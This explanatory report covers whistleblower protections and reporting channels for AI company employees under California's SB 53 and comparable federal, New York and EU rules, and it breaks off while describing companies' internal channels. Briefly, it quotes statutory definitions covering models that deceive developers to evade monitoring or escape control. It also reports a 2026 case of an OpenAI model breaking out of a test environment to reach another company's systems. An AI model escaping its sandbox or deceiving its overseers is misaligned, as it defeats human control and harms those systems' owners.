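# Whistleblower Channels for AI Company Employees and Regulators' Annual Statistics on Their Reports

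## What the reporting channels and annual reports are

A reporting channel is a set route for raising a concern about an organisation with someone able to look into it. It is internal if it leads to someone inside the company, such as a compliance officer or the board, and external if it leads to a public authority. Some authorities also publish an annual report on the whistleblower reports they have handled, giving totals without names. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), certain employees of the companies that build the most powerful AI models can take a concern to the state's Attorney General, and the company may not punish them for it. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must also produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about these employees' reports.

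The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts employees' reports from the Public Records Act, which lets journalists and other members of the public request state documents. The annual report will therefore probably be the only regular way for people outside government to learn whether anyone uses the channel.

### Why regulators depend on insiders

An official who wants to know whether a new model is dangerous starts out knowing far less about it than the company that trained it. The company's staff ran the tests, know which tests they skipped, and may have worked with the model for months before anyone outside saw it. *SB 53* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of an early draft of that bill, says that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate these systems without inside information.

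Public disclosure closes only part of the gap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they reveal. On average, the companies scored 47% for information about risks, 31% for what they do to reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models once in use. The scores are based on the companies' own submissions, and SB 53 has since required more disclosure. But each company still writes its own disclosures. It publishes its own safety framework, may redact trade secrets, and (if it is large enough) sends the state a summary of how it assessed the risks of using its models internally. An employee who did the underlying work can tell whether the summary matches it, but an official who has only the summary mostly can't.

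Much of this case comes from people who wanted a law, and it rests more on argument and past examples than on measurement. Twenty-two groups backing a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, wrote that employees rather than regulators have "consistently been among the first to warn" about the technologies they build, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's author. That seems plausible, but nobody can calculate how often employees give such warnings, because the ones they kept to themselves can't be counted.

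### Dangers that break no law

California already had a general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. It forbids retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other harm done to someone for reporting. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of law. That condition is easy to meet in an old and heavily regulated industry. A faulty valve in a refinery, for example, very likely breaches some safety rule, so whoever reports the valve also reports a violation.

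In 2024, an engineer at an AI company might have learned that managers had released a model without following the company's own safety policy. Because the policy was voluntary, ignoring it may not have broken any existing law, as Bommasani and colleagues point out with this same example. In that case, the general statute would not have protected the engineer for reporting it, even if the release was dangerous. The engineer had probably also signed a confidentiality agreement. The bill's sponsors told the Senate Judiciary Committee that such agreements often limit nearly every disclosure that the law does not expressly protect.

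In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024).

SB 53 turns part of what developers had promised voluntarily into a legal duty. A large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework now faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, so an engineer who reports that failure is now reporting a violation of the law. SB 53 also protects reports of catastrophic danger when the company has broken no rule, though the tests for that protection are demanding.

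The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to the second part in a joint letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of 11 September. They argued that lawmakers had deliberately tied the older protections to illegal acts so that everyone could tell which reports qualify. They also said that "danger" is subjective and that researchers may disagree about what counts as a risk. The objection has some merit, because an investigator can check an alleged violation against the text of a law, but assessing a danger requires judging what a model might do. The Legislature kept the danger ground anyway, so any yearly count of these reports will depend partly on what individual employees consider dangerous.

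### The terms in California's law

SB 53 defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in annual revenue in the preceding year. The law's special protections apply to covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

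The two other definitions that matter most each appear twice in the Act, with small differences. The versions that govern whistleblowing are in the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*.

Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a foundation model, will materially contribute to a disaster of a set size. The disaster must come from a single incident, and it must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. In that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

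- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, either in a cyberattack or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Legislature excluded risks that come from information people could find in much the same form somewhere other than a foundation model, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

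The term covers mass casualties or billion-dollar destruction in one event in which the model plays a real part. Because the harm must come from a "single incident", a model that slightly worsened thousands of separate medical decisions would fall outside the definition, however many patients died. The July 2025 draft also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", which might have covered some slower harms, but the Act omits those words.

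A critical safety incident is any of four events:

- someone without authority gets into a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine what the model does), changes them or copies them out, and this leads to death, bodily injury or damage to property;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
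- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside any test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Business and Professions Code has another version of this list, which determines which incidents companies must report to the state. That version covers only frontier models and leaves out stolen weights that lead to no harm worse than property damage. The list in the whistleblower chapter determines which employees are covered, based on their work.

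Employees mostly won't report critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General's figures mostly won't count them. Every incident on the list of critical safety incidents, except deception by a model, requires that harm has already happened, but an employee who is worried about a model is usually warning of something that has not happened yet. The company has no duty to report that concern as an incident. If the concern reaches the state from inside the company, it will most likely be as a whistleblower's report of a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act.

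A report is anonymous if the recipient does not know who sent it, and confidential if the recipient knows who sent it but must not reveal their identity.

### From OpenAI's exit papers to SB 53

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, described the exit agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees. According to her account, reproduced in part in Willison (2024), it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which Piper said was likely worth millions of dollars. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that the company had never used the equity clause and that he had not known about it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). On 23 May OpenAI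 told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the ban on criticism. The ban remained in agreements where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

So the clause may never have caused anyone to lose shares, but it could still have kept employees quiet, because they could not know whether the company would enforce it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by declining to sign the agreement, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

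Kokotajlo and Hilton were among the thirteen people who signed the *Right to Warn* letter of 4 June 2024. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI staff, and all four who still worked there withheld their names. The signatories asked AI companies not to make or enforce agreements against criticism of their handling of risks; to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and an independent expert body; to let staff raise these concerns openly, as long as trade secrets stay protected; and not to retaliate against someone who makes confidential information public after other routes have failed. They accepted that people should try an adequate anonymous route first, once one existed. The letter does not propose a statute.

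SB 1047, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety protocols before training, to be able to shut a model down, and to hire outside auditors, under the oversight of a new state board. It would also have protected employees who reported non-compliance to the Labor Commissioner or the Attorney General. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and he wanted a framework based on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do.

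He then asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group. Bommasani and colleagues wrote its report, which was published in final form on 17 June 2025. They took no position on any bill, but they named whistleblower protections as a key tool for transparency and suggested that lawmakers might protect good-faith reports about conduct beyond lawbreaking. Otherwise, they mostly laid out the choices. For example, covering contractors as well as employees may bring more accountability, but it also requires companies to build more channels.

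Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 already included protections for employees when the Senate Judiciary Committee heard it in April 2025. That version also proposed a public computing cluster, but it did not require an annual report.

### How the annual report entered the bill

The bill gained its annual report requirement at a hearing on 16 July 2025. By then it also required developers to notify the Attorney General of critical safety incidents. In its analysis for the hearing, *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that only the Attorney General would see the incident reports, so other decision-makers able to respond might overlook a serious risk. Wiener agreed to an amendment requiring the Attorney General to produce a yearly report from 1 January 2027. It would cover critical safety incidents, reports from employees, and summaries of the independent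 audits that another amendment required from 2030.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relied on the working group for its reasons, quoting a passage on how governments in other fields learn from pooled reports of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses. That passage is about developers and users who report what went wrong after release. Bommasani and colleagues discuss whistleblowers in a different chapter, and the committee gave no separate argument for adding up employees' reports. I think most readers would say it should have, because a count of incidents roughly tracks how often things go wrong, while a count of employees' reports also depends on how many people dare to write.

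In the amendments of 5 September, legislators dropped the independent audits and the auditors' summaries, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also moved incident reports from the Attorney General to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, and required each office to write its own annual report.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis is slightly inconsistent about which agency reports on employees' disclosures. Its list of the bill's provisions and its comments on whistleblowers both assign the report on incidents to the Office of Emergency Services and the report on employees' disclosures to the Attorney General. But in its comments on incident reporting, the Office of Emergency Services publishes a summary of both. That sentence is almost word for word the one from July with the name of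 the agency changed, so it is probably a leftover. Under the Act that Newsom signed on 29 September, the Office of Emergency Services reports on incidents, and the Attorney General reports on what covered employees disclosed.

The committee did not explain the move, although in July it had asked whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat. The split makes it harder to compare employees' reports with companies' reports. If one office received both, its staff could notice that an employee had described in March an event that the company reported in June or never reported. The two offices may still share reports, but the Act does not require them to compare them. The loss of the audits also leaves employees as one of the few independent checks on what a company writes about itself. However, the Act now expressly bars the Attorney General's report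 from including information that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality, a safeguard the July text lacked.

Federal law could still override all of this, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025, Transparency International U.S. (2025) published a coalition letter opposing any federal measure that would override state AI laws. The signatories called such a measure a threat to whistleblowers inside AI companies.

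### From a concern to a published figure

There are six stages between an employee's worry and the number a legislator reads: concern, report, review, count, publication and interpretation. Cases drop out along the way. Suppose that in one year, covered employees at California's frontier developers encounter ten situations they ought to report. They say nothing about four, report three only through their company's internal channel, and report the other three to the Attorney General. The reporting rate, the share of situations worth reporting that are reported, is then 60% overall and 30% for the external channel.

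The Attorney General's staff review two of the three reports before they draw up the annual report, which includes only reviewed reports. If both concern the same test at the same company, the staff have to decide whether to count them as one or two. They also have to decide how much detail to print beside the figure, because when few people could have made the reports, a colleague may work out who one of them is, a problem called small-count disclosure. A legislator who finds a 1 or a 2 in the annual report then has to judge what it implies about the ten.

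## Checking who is protected and for which concerns

Anyone may write to California's Attorney General about an AI company, but whether the company may then punish an employee for doing so depends mostly on two sections of the state's Labor Code. Section 1107.1, which SB 53 added, applies only to frontier developers, while the older, general section 1102.5 applies to employers in every industry.

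Protection under both sections depends on who the person is, what the concern is, what grounds the person has for believing it, and who receives it. A report that fails one section's requirements on any of these points is not protected under that section, but may still be protected under the other.

### The four tests

Section 1107.1, as reproduced by FindLaw, protects covered employees of a frontier developer, while Section 1102.5 protects any employee. Both sections are in California's Labor Code, so they cover only people whose employment contracts are under California law, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. A researcher on a London contract may therefore have no claim under either section, even if she works on a model her company trains in San Francisco.

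Protection also depends on the employer. In January 2026, LawAI listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list is probably longer now. Someone who works on training runs may also know that their employer has passed 10^26 operations when the public doesn't.

Section 1107.1 lets an employee report either that the company has violated SB 53's rules for developers or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The danger must be specific as well as catastrophic, so a general worry that models are improving too fast would probably not qualify, even though the outcome the employee fears would easily exceed 50 deaths. Under section 1102.5, the concern must be a violation of law, but any law counts, including SB 53.

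The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out some very large harms. LawAI points out that the Act counts a cyberattack only if it happens without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a human directs a model to carry out falls outside the definition at any scale. Autonomous attacks must still be large enough to count. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) find it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and told a government body. Under section 1107.1 the answer would depend on what the employee expected. If an engineer foresaw a break-in at one company but not a billion dollars of damage, the risk would probably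 be too small to count.

Both sections require the employee to have reasonable cause for their belief. An employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected if the information gave good grounds for the conclusion at the time. The employee doesn't have to prove that a catastrophe is coming, and LawAI considers the standard friendly to whistleblowers and consistent with California's earlier law. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, says that whistleblowers would have to show a foreseeable and material risk, which goes beyond the good-faith belief that such laws usually require. This makes the test sound harder than it is, but Luskin has a point about what the employee must have grounds to believe. It is much easier to have good grounds for thinking a model dangerous than for thinking it could kill or seriously injure 51 people in a single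 incident.

An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous internal process that large developers must provide, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation under section 1107.1. LawAI gives the example of a covered employee who honestly submits a thinly supported concern. If her managers work out who wrote it and retaliate, she has no claim under that section, even though she used the process properly.

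The last test is who receives the report. A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Employees don't have to report to the company first. Luskin finds it unclear whether the Act means California's Attorney General or the federal one, but this probably matters little, because the federal Attorney General is a federal authority. It matters more that neither Luskin nor LawAI can say whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, so an employee who wants to brief a senator should get legal advice first.

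Section 1102.5 has a longer list of recipients, which includes any government or law enforcement agency, any public body holding an inquiry, and any colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. As a result, an employee is protected for telling the Office of Emergency Services about a violation of law, but not about a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, even though that office receives companies' own incident reports. Neither section expressly protects someone who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

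### Breaches for everyone, dangers for a few

Any employee of a frontier developer may report that the company has broken the law, but only a covered employee may report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Section 1107.1 states that it does not limit the right of other employees to report violations of SB 53 under section 1102.5. Luskin is unsure what the drafters intended, and reads this as an admission that many potential whistleblowers fall outside the new protections. That reading is right, but it seems clear enough that other employees keep the protection of the older section 1102.5, which now also covers reports of SB 53 violations.

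LawAI lists the new violations that any employee can report. They include these:

- a large developer makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks or how it manages them;
- a large developer does not follow its own published safety framework, or changes it materially without publishing a justification;
- a developer does not tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
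- a developer releases a new model without publishing the required transparency report, or leaves out required information.

An employee outside the covered group who fears a danger should look for a related breach. For example, a product engineer who thinks a model is unsafe to release has no protection for reporting that opinion. But if the company's framework promised a particular test before release and nobody ran it, she can report the missing test, and she will describe the danger when she explains why the test mattered. This works less well at a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million, which has fewer duties to breach.

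A model can be dangerous even when the company has followed all its rules, and companies need not report such a danger before it does harm. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, complain that this leaves the warning to employees, so a great deal depends on which employees are covered.

The definition covers those responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, which include a theft of model weights that causes a loss of property. LawAI observes that anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for preventing such a theft, so on a broad reading a substantial share of a company's staff could qualify. On a narrow reading, only the safety team qualifies, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are likely covered, but that a court may have to decide.

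The broad reading seems closer to the text, since any one of assessing, managing or addressing the risk is enough. But "responsible for" suggests assigned work, so an engineer who notices a flaw in a model's safeguards while fixing something else may not qualify even on the broad reading. A job description or written goals that mention risk work would be useful evidence for an employee in doubt.

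Disputes like this one have decided many cases under an older federal law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) recounts a complaint by Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who wrote the law's whistleblower clause, that the Department of Labor's narrow readings had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many of those employees lost because they worked for a private subsidiary of the public company. The 1,000 figure comes from critics of the Department, and some of the cases may have been weak for other reasons. Congress extended the clause to subsidiaries in 2010, eight years after the law passed, and in 2014 the Supreme Court confirmed that it covered employees of contractors. A later amendment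 of this kind would do little for an AI employee who had already lost the first case on "covered employee".

### What a court can do about retaliation

Employees who suffer retaliation rarely have a document in which the company admits it, so Section 1107.1 splits the burden of proof. Suppose a safety researcher reports a danger in March and her manager dismisses her in April, citing poor work. She must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard). It need not be the only or main reason. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably stricter standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A critical performance review from January would help the company prove this, but one written a week after her report mostly wouldn't.

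Employees who report a violation under section 1102.5 get the same reversal of the burden through neighbouring sections of the Code, according to LawAI.

The rule helps only someone whose concern has passed the earlier tests. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. The burden rule suits a dispute like this, where the timing suggests retaliation but the company gives another reason. But a product's effects on children are not a catastrophic risk under the Act, so an employee in that position would need to have reported a violation of law for the rule to apply.

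Because a lawsuit may take years, the Act also lets the employee ask the court for an injunction, which could, for example, stop a dismissal or demotion while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. When deciding on a temporary order, it must consider whether other covered employees would be afraid to use their rights. The company can't suspend the order by appealing, but it may still discipline the employee for conduct unrelated to the claim.

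The financial remedies are less certain. The court may award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. Luskin objects that the section does not mention back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, which are typical of whistleblower laws, and expects litigation over what an employee can recover. LawAI writes that a whistleblower who sues would be entitled to damages. The two views can be reconciled because section 1107.1 adds its remedies to those available under all other California laws, so an employee may be able to claim damages on another basis. One possibility, which Luskin recommends, is California's common-law claim for wrongful discharge, available when a dismissal violates public policy. That claim has no 50-casualty threshold, but it concerns dismissal, so it offers little to someone the company has quietly moved off important work. Luskin also notes that SB 53 leaves arbitration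 agreements in place, which can keep a dispute out of open court.

California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer only up to $10,000 for each violation. That is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer and 1% of the maximum penalty for other violations of SB 53. A company deciding whether to retaliate would worry more about the employee's lawsuit and the publicity than about the fine.

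### Five people with a concern

A safety researcher at a frontier developer tests models for biological risks. Her results suggest that the next model gives expert-level help in making a pathogen, and managers have decided to release it without a filter. Assessing this risk is her job, so she is a covered employee on any reading. The Act lists weapons assistance, the potential casualties exceed 50, and the test results give her reasonable cause. She may report the danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or her manager. Section 1107.1 does not protect her if she gives the results to a journalist.

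A contractor who ran the same tests and got the same results would have much weaker protection, because both sections apply to employees. Both LawAI and Ganz and Koch think a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that he is really an employee. Someone who works for an independent evaluation organisation could hardly argue that, and Ganz and Koch warn that the developer can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop such people from raising the matter with its board or a regulator. The contractor can still write to the Attorney General, but he can't count on the law to protect him if the company ends his contract.

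A former employee's protection depends on when he reported. If he reported while still employed and the company then dismissed him, he can sue, since this is the case the law was written for. If he left first and reported later, the answer is less clear, because section 1107.1 refers to employees without mentioning former ones. He has one decent argument, which is that the section forbids a developer to enter into or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from disclosing, and people usually sign exit agreements while still employed. A court might therefore refuse to enforce a clause like the one in OpenAI's old exit papers against a report to the Attorney General. Even so, someone planning to resign would be safer reporting before the last day.

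Section 1102.5 can protect even a recruiter who isn't a covered employee. Suppose her employer, a large frontier developer, states in its published framework that a team of ten reviews every model before release. She knows the team has two members, because managers told her to stop filling the other posts. She may not know whether the models are dangerous, but a materially false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk violates SB 53, and her hiring records give her reasonable cause to believe this statement was false. The section therefore protects her if she tells the Attorney General, the Office of Emergency Services or her manager.

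An engineer fears that a model controlling equipment at a chemical plant will make an error and cause an explosion that kills 40 people. Forty deaths alone are below the threshold, but the Act counts deaths and serious injuries together. Another 11 serious injuries would be enough, and such an explosion would very likely injure many others. The larger problem is that an ordinary control error is not weapons assistance, a cyberattack, a crime or an escape from the developer's control, so it would probably fall outside the definition even if it killed 400 people. Neither section protects the engineer unless he can connect his fear to a broken rule.

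In practice, the list of qualifying events and the single-incident requirement may exclude more reports than the 50-death threshold, which critics have concentrated on. LawAI calls the threshold unprecedented and observes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. But people who fear a model-assisted pathogen can rarely tell whether it would kill 49 people or 5,000, and they need only reasonable cause to think that the harm could pass the threshold.

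### Federal, New York and European law

Laws that other legislators have passed or proposed would give stronger protection to three of these five people: the contractor, the former employee and the engineer.

| Law | Whom it protects | Concerns it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1107.1 | Covered employees of frontier developers | Catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
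| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees | Violations of any law | In force |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) | Employees and independent contractors, current and former | Violations of federal law involving AI; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could allow theft of advanced AI | Bill, pending in November 2026 |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees and contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | In force |
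| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, and family members of those who report | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | In force |

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover employers of any size and would not require a concern to involve a minimum number of deaths. It would protect reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the Secretary had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or require arbitration first. Senator Chuck Grassley's office says the bill is a response to restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements.

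The former employee and the contractor would both qualify, unless the contractor belonged to an outside evaluation organisation. Gitau and colleagues explain that such organisations often test a developer's model under an unpaid partnership, so their evaluators have no employment or contract with that developer. The recruiter would have less protection than under California law, because the bill covers only violations of federal law and a false safety framework violates state law.

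The engineer's case is less simple. The U.S. Senate bill covers a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, though Sayidali and colleagues describe it as protecting anyone who discloses such a danger. A month earlier, Gitau and colleagues, who include the same three people, had warned that this phrase makes the employee establish both the danger and the inadequate response, and that a company could point to any token response as a defence. They want Congress to delete the phrase. The problem is real but smaller than they suggest, because the bill also protects reports of conduct that the person "reasonably believes" to be a violation. The engineer would need good grounds for thinking the response was inadequate, but wouldn't have to prove that it was.

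Gitau and colleagues also find the bill weaker than California's law in some ways, because it provides no injunctions and no fine for the company. They propose a penalty of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $500 million, that would be up to $5 million, or 500 times California's maximum. They also want the bill to mention equity explicitly, because courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares, which could matter more than double pay to senior staff at an AI company.

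None of this is law yet. Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, according to the official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the original bill in late September by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block, and that it was still pending on 5 November. The defence bill was also unfinished in mid-November, and its future after the midterm elections was uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If neither bill passes before this Congress ends in early January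 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the proposal.

New York's general statute, Labor Law 740, already gives people who work in the state much of the protection the federal bill would. According to LawAI, it protects contractors and covers reports of substantial and specific dangers even when no law is broken. Significant harm to even one person can be enough, so the 40 deaths in the engineer's case would easily meet the threshold.

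New York and Illinois also have safety laws for frontier developers, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Such a law can help a whistleblower even without a retaliation clause, because it creates duties that a company can break. In New York, an employee could report a breach of the RAISE Act as a violation of law under the state's general whistleblower statute. More specific protections need to be checked in the enacted text rather than an earlier version of the bill, because legislators can drop them late, as California's did with protections for contractors.

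Congress could also displace all these state safety laws. Representative Lori Trahan's office says her package with Representative Jay Obernolte would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The draft had its own whistleblower protections. But if SB 53's duties no longer bound developers, section 1102.5 would lose most of its new use, because the recruiter could hardly report a breach of a state duty that no longer applied.

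In Europe, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Like section 1102.5, it mainly covers breaches of law, so it does less for someone worried about a danger that breaks no law. It also protects whistleblowers' family members from retaliation. LawAI thinks California should have done the same, because both partners in San Francisco area couples often work in AI. Ganz and Koch suggest that American employees might take their concerns to the reporting channel of the EU's AI Office if no American agency has the expertise. However, the AI Office is not among the recipients listed in section 1107.1.

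### Whether the protection is an illusion

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments to the bill for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. Ganz and Koch similarly object that legislators cut protection for outside evaluators at the last minute. Luskin goes furthest, predicting that courts will dismiss many valid cases and that the law will be "all but unusable for whistleblowers". These critics are mostly researchers and campaigners who want stronger laws. Koch and Ganz also helped write both analyses of the federal bill, so the articles represent fewer independent views than their number suggests.

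There is a case for the narrower law, though its supporters have written little of it down. LawAI, which is mostly critical of it, accepts that people responsible for safety incidents are likely to be best placed to assess a risk, so their reports should be better informed. The business groups that opposed the danger ground argued that danger is subjective, and a high numerical threshold partly addresses that objection by excluding disputes over minor hazards. A defender could add that the Attorney General's office is only beginning to hire people who understand AI, and that too many poorly founded warnings might cause it to miss a serious one.

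This argument supports the threshold better than it supports the limits on who may report. The reasonable-cause test already denies protection to people who don't know what they are talking about, so restricting the danger ground to certain employees mostly excludes people who have good grounds but hold the wrong job or type of contract. Contractors are the clearest example, because frontier companies often use them for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The Legislature could have required strong grounds from everyone and left out the job test.

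Federal law has for decades protected government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger, so courts have some experience with such a threshold. Sayidali and colleagues say that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up, which means judges can apply a danger test before anyone has died. The comparison isn't perfect, since a danger inside a government agency is usually more familiar than one from an untested model, and easier for a judge to assess.

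SB 53 gives an outside evaluator nothing, so "illusion" is a fair word for its protection in that case. But the recruiter can now report a false framework as a violation of law, so the word doesn't fit her situation. The state can also widen her kind of protection without new legislation. According to Ganz and Koch, the Office of Emergency Services can specify what companies must put in their risk assessments. The more precise those requirements are, the more dangers will also be violations that any employee may report.

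## Choosing a channel and making the report

A covered employee in California who fears that a model is dangerous can tell her company, the state Attorney General, a federal authority, or any combination of these. New York's Attorney General and the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, also invite reports from people inside AI companies. In practice, these channels probably differ most in whether the recipient can reply to someone who reports anonymously.

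| Channel | Who may use it | What it accepts | Anonymous or confidential | Replies and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal process at a large frontier developer | Covered employees; a company may admit others | Catastrophic dangers; violations of SB 53 | Anonymous | Monthly updates |
| California Attorney General's hotline | Anyone | Possible violations of law or of fiduciary duties; from covered employees, also catastrophic dangers | Confidential during the initial review | None required |
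| New York Attorney General's portal | Anyone with inside knowledge | Dangerous or illegal conduct at AI companies | Anonymous if the reporter wishes | Two-way messages; no announced deadline |
| European AI Office's tool | People with a professional link to a provider | Breaches of the AI Act; practices that endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust | Anonymous if the reporter wishes | Two-way messages; feedback normally within three months |

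### The internal process at large developers

Section 1107.1, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires only large frontier developers to have an anonymous internal reporting process, though some law-firm alerts mistakenly tell clients that every frontier developer needs one. The neighbouring subsections apply to frontier developers of every size. They forbid retaliation and require companies to tell covered employees about their rights. An employee at a smaller developer should therefore receive a notice but may not have an anonymous channel.

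A company can give that notice by keeping it posted in the workplace, with equivalents for new and remote staff, or by sending it to each covered employee every year and having them acknowledge it. If the company sends the notice only to people it regards as covered, an employee whose status is later disputed can use the acknowledgement as decent evidence that they are covered.

The company must give anyone who uses the process a monthly update on its investigation and response. That person may be anonymous, so the company needs a way to message someone it can't identify, which a one-way web form doesn't allow. The company must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. LawAI considers this the most important feature because it gives the board an overview of employees' concerns and a check on the channel itself.

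If the employee alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company does not have to share the quarterly material with that person. But nothing in the subsection stops an accused officer from running the channel or choosing the investigator. The exclusion also requires an allegation of wrongdoing, so a report that only criticises a release decision would still go to the chief executive who made it. An employee who wants an officer left out should name the officer and state the alleged wrongdoing plainly.

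The Legislature did not define a "reasonable" process. LawAI worries that a company could give the channel to its in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive who might be the subject of a report. It also expects that companies can often work out who wrote an anonymous report, and notes that the Act does not expressly forbid them to try. Limiting the channel to covered employees makes the writer easier to identify, because fewer people could have sent the report.

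### What the companies publish about their own channels

OpenAI has published the most detailed policy (OpenAI, 2026). Everyone who works for the company may use it, including contractors and interns. OpenAI asks contractors to go to their own employer first unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. Its anonymous Integrity Line takes spoken and written reports and lets the compliance team exchange messages with the reporter. The company says it can't see metadata that would identify the reporter.

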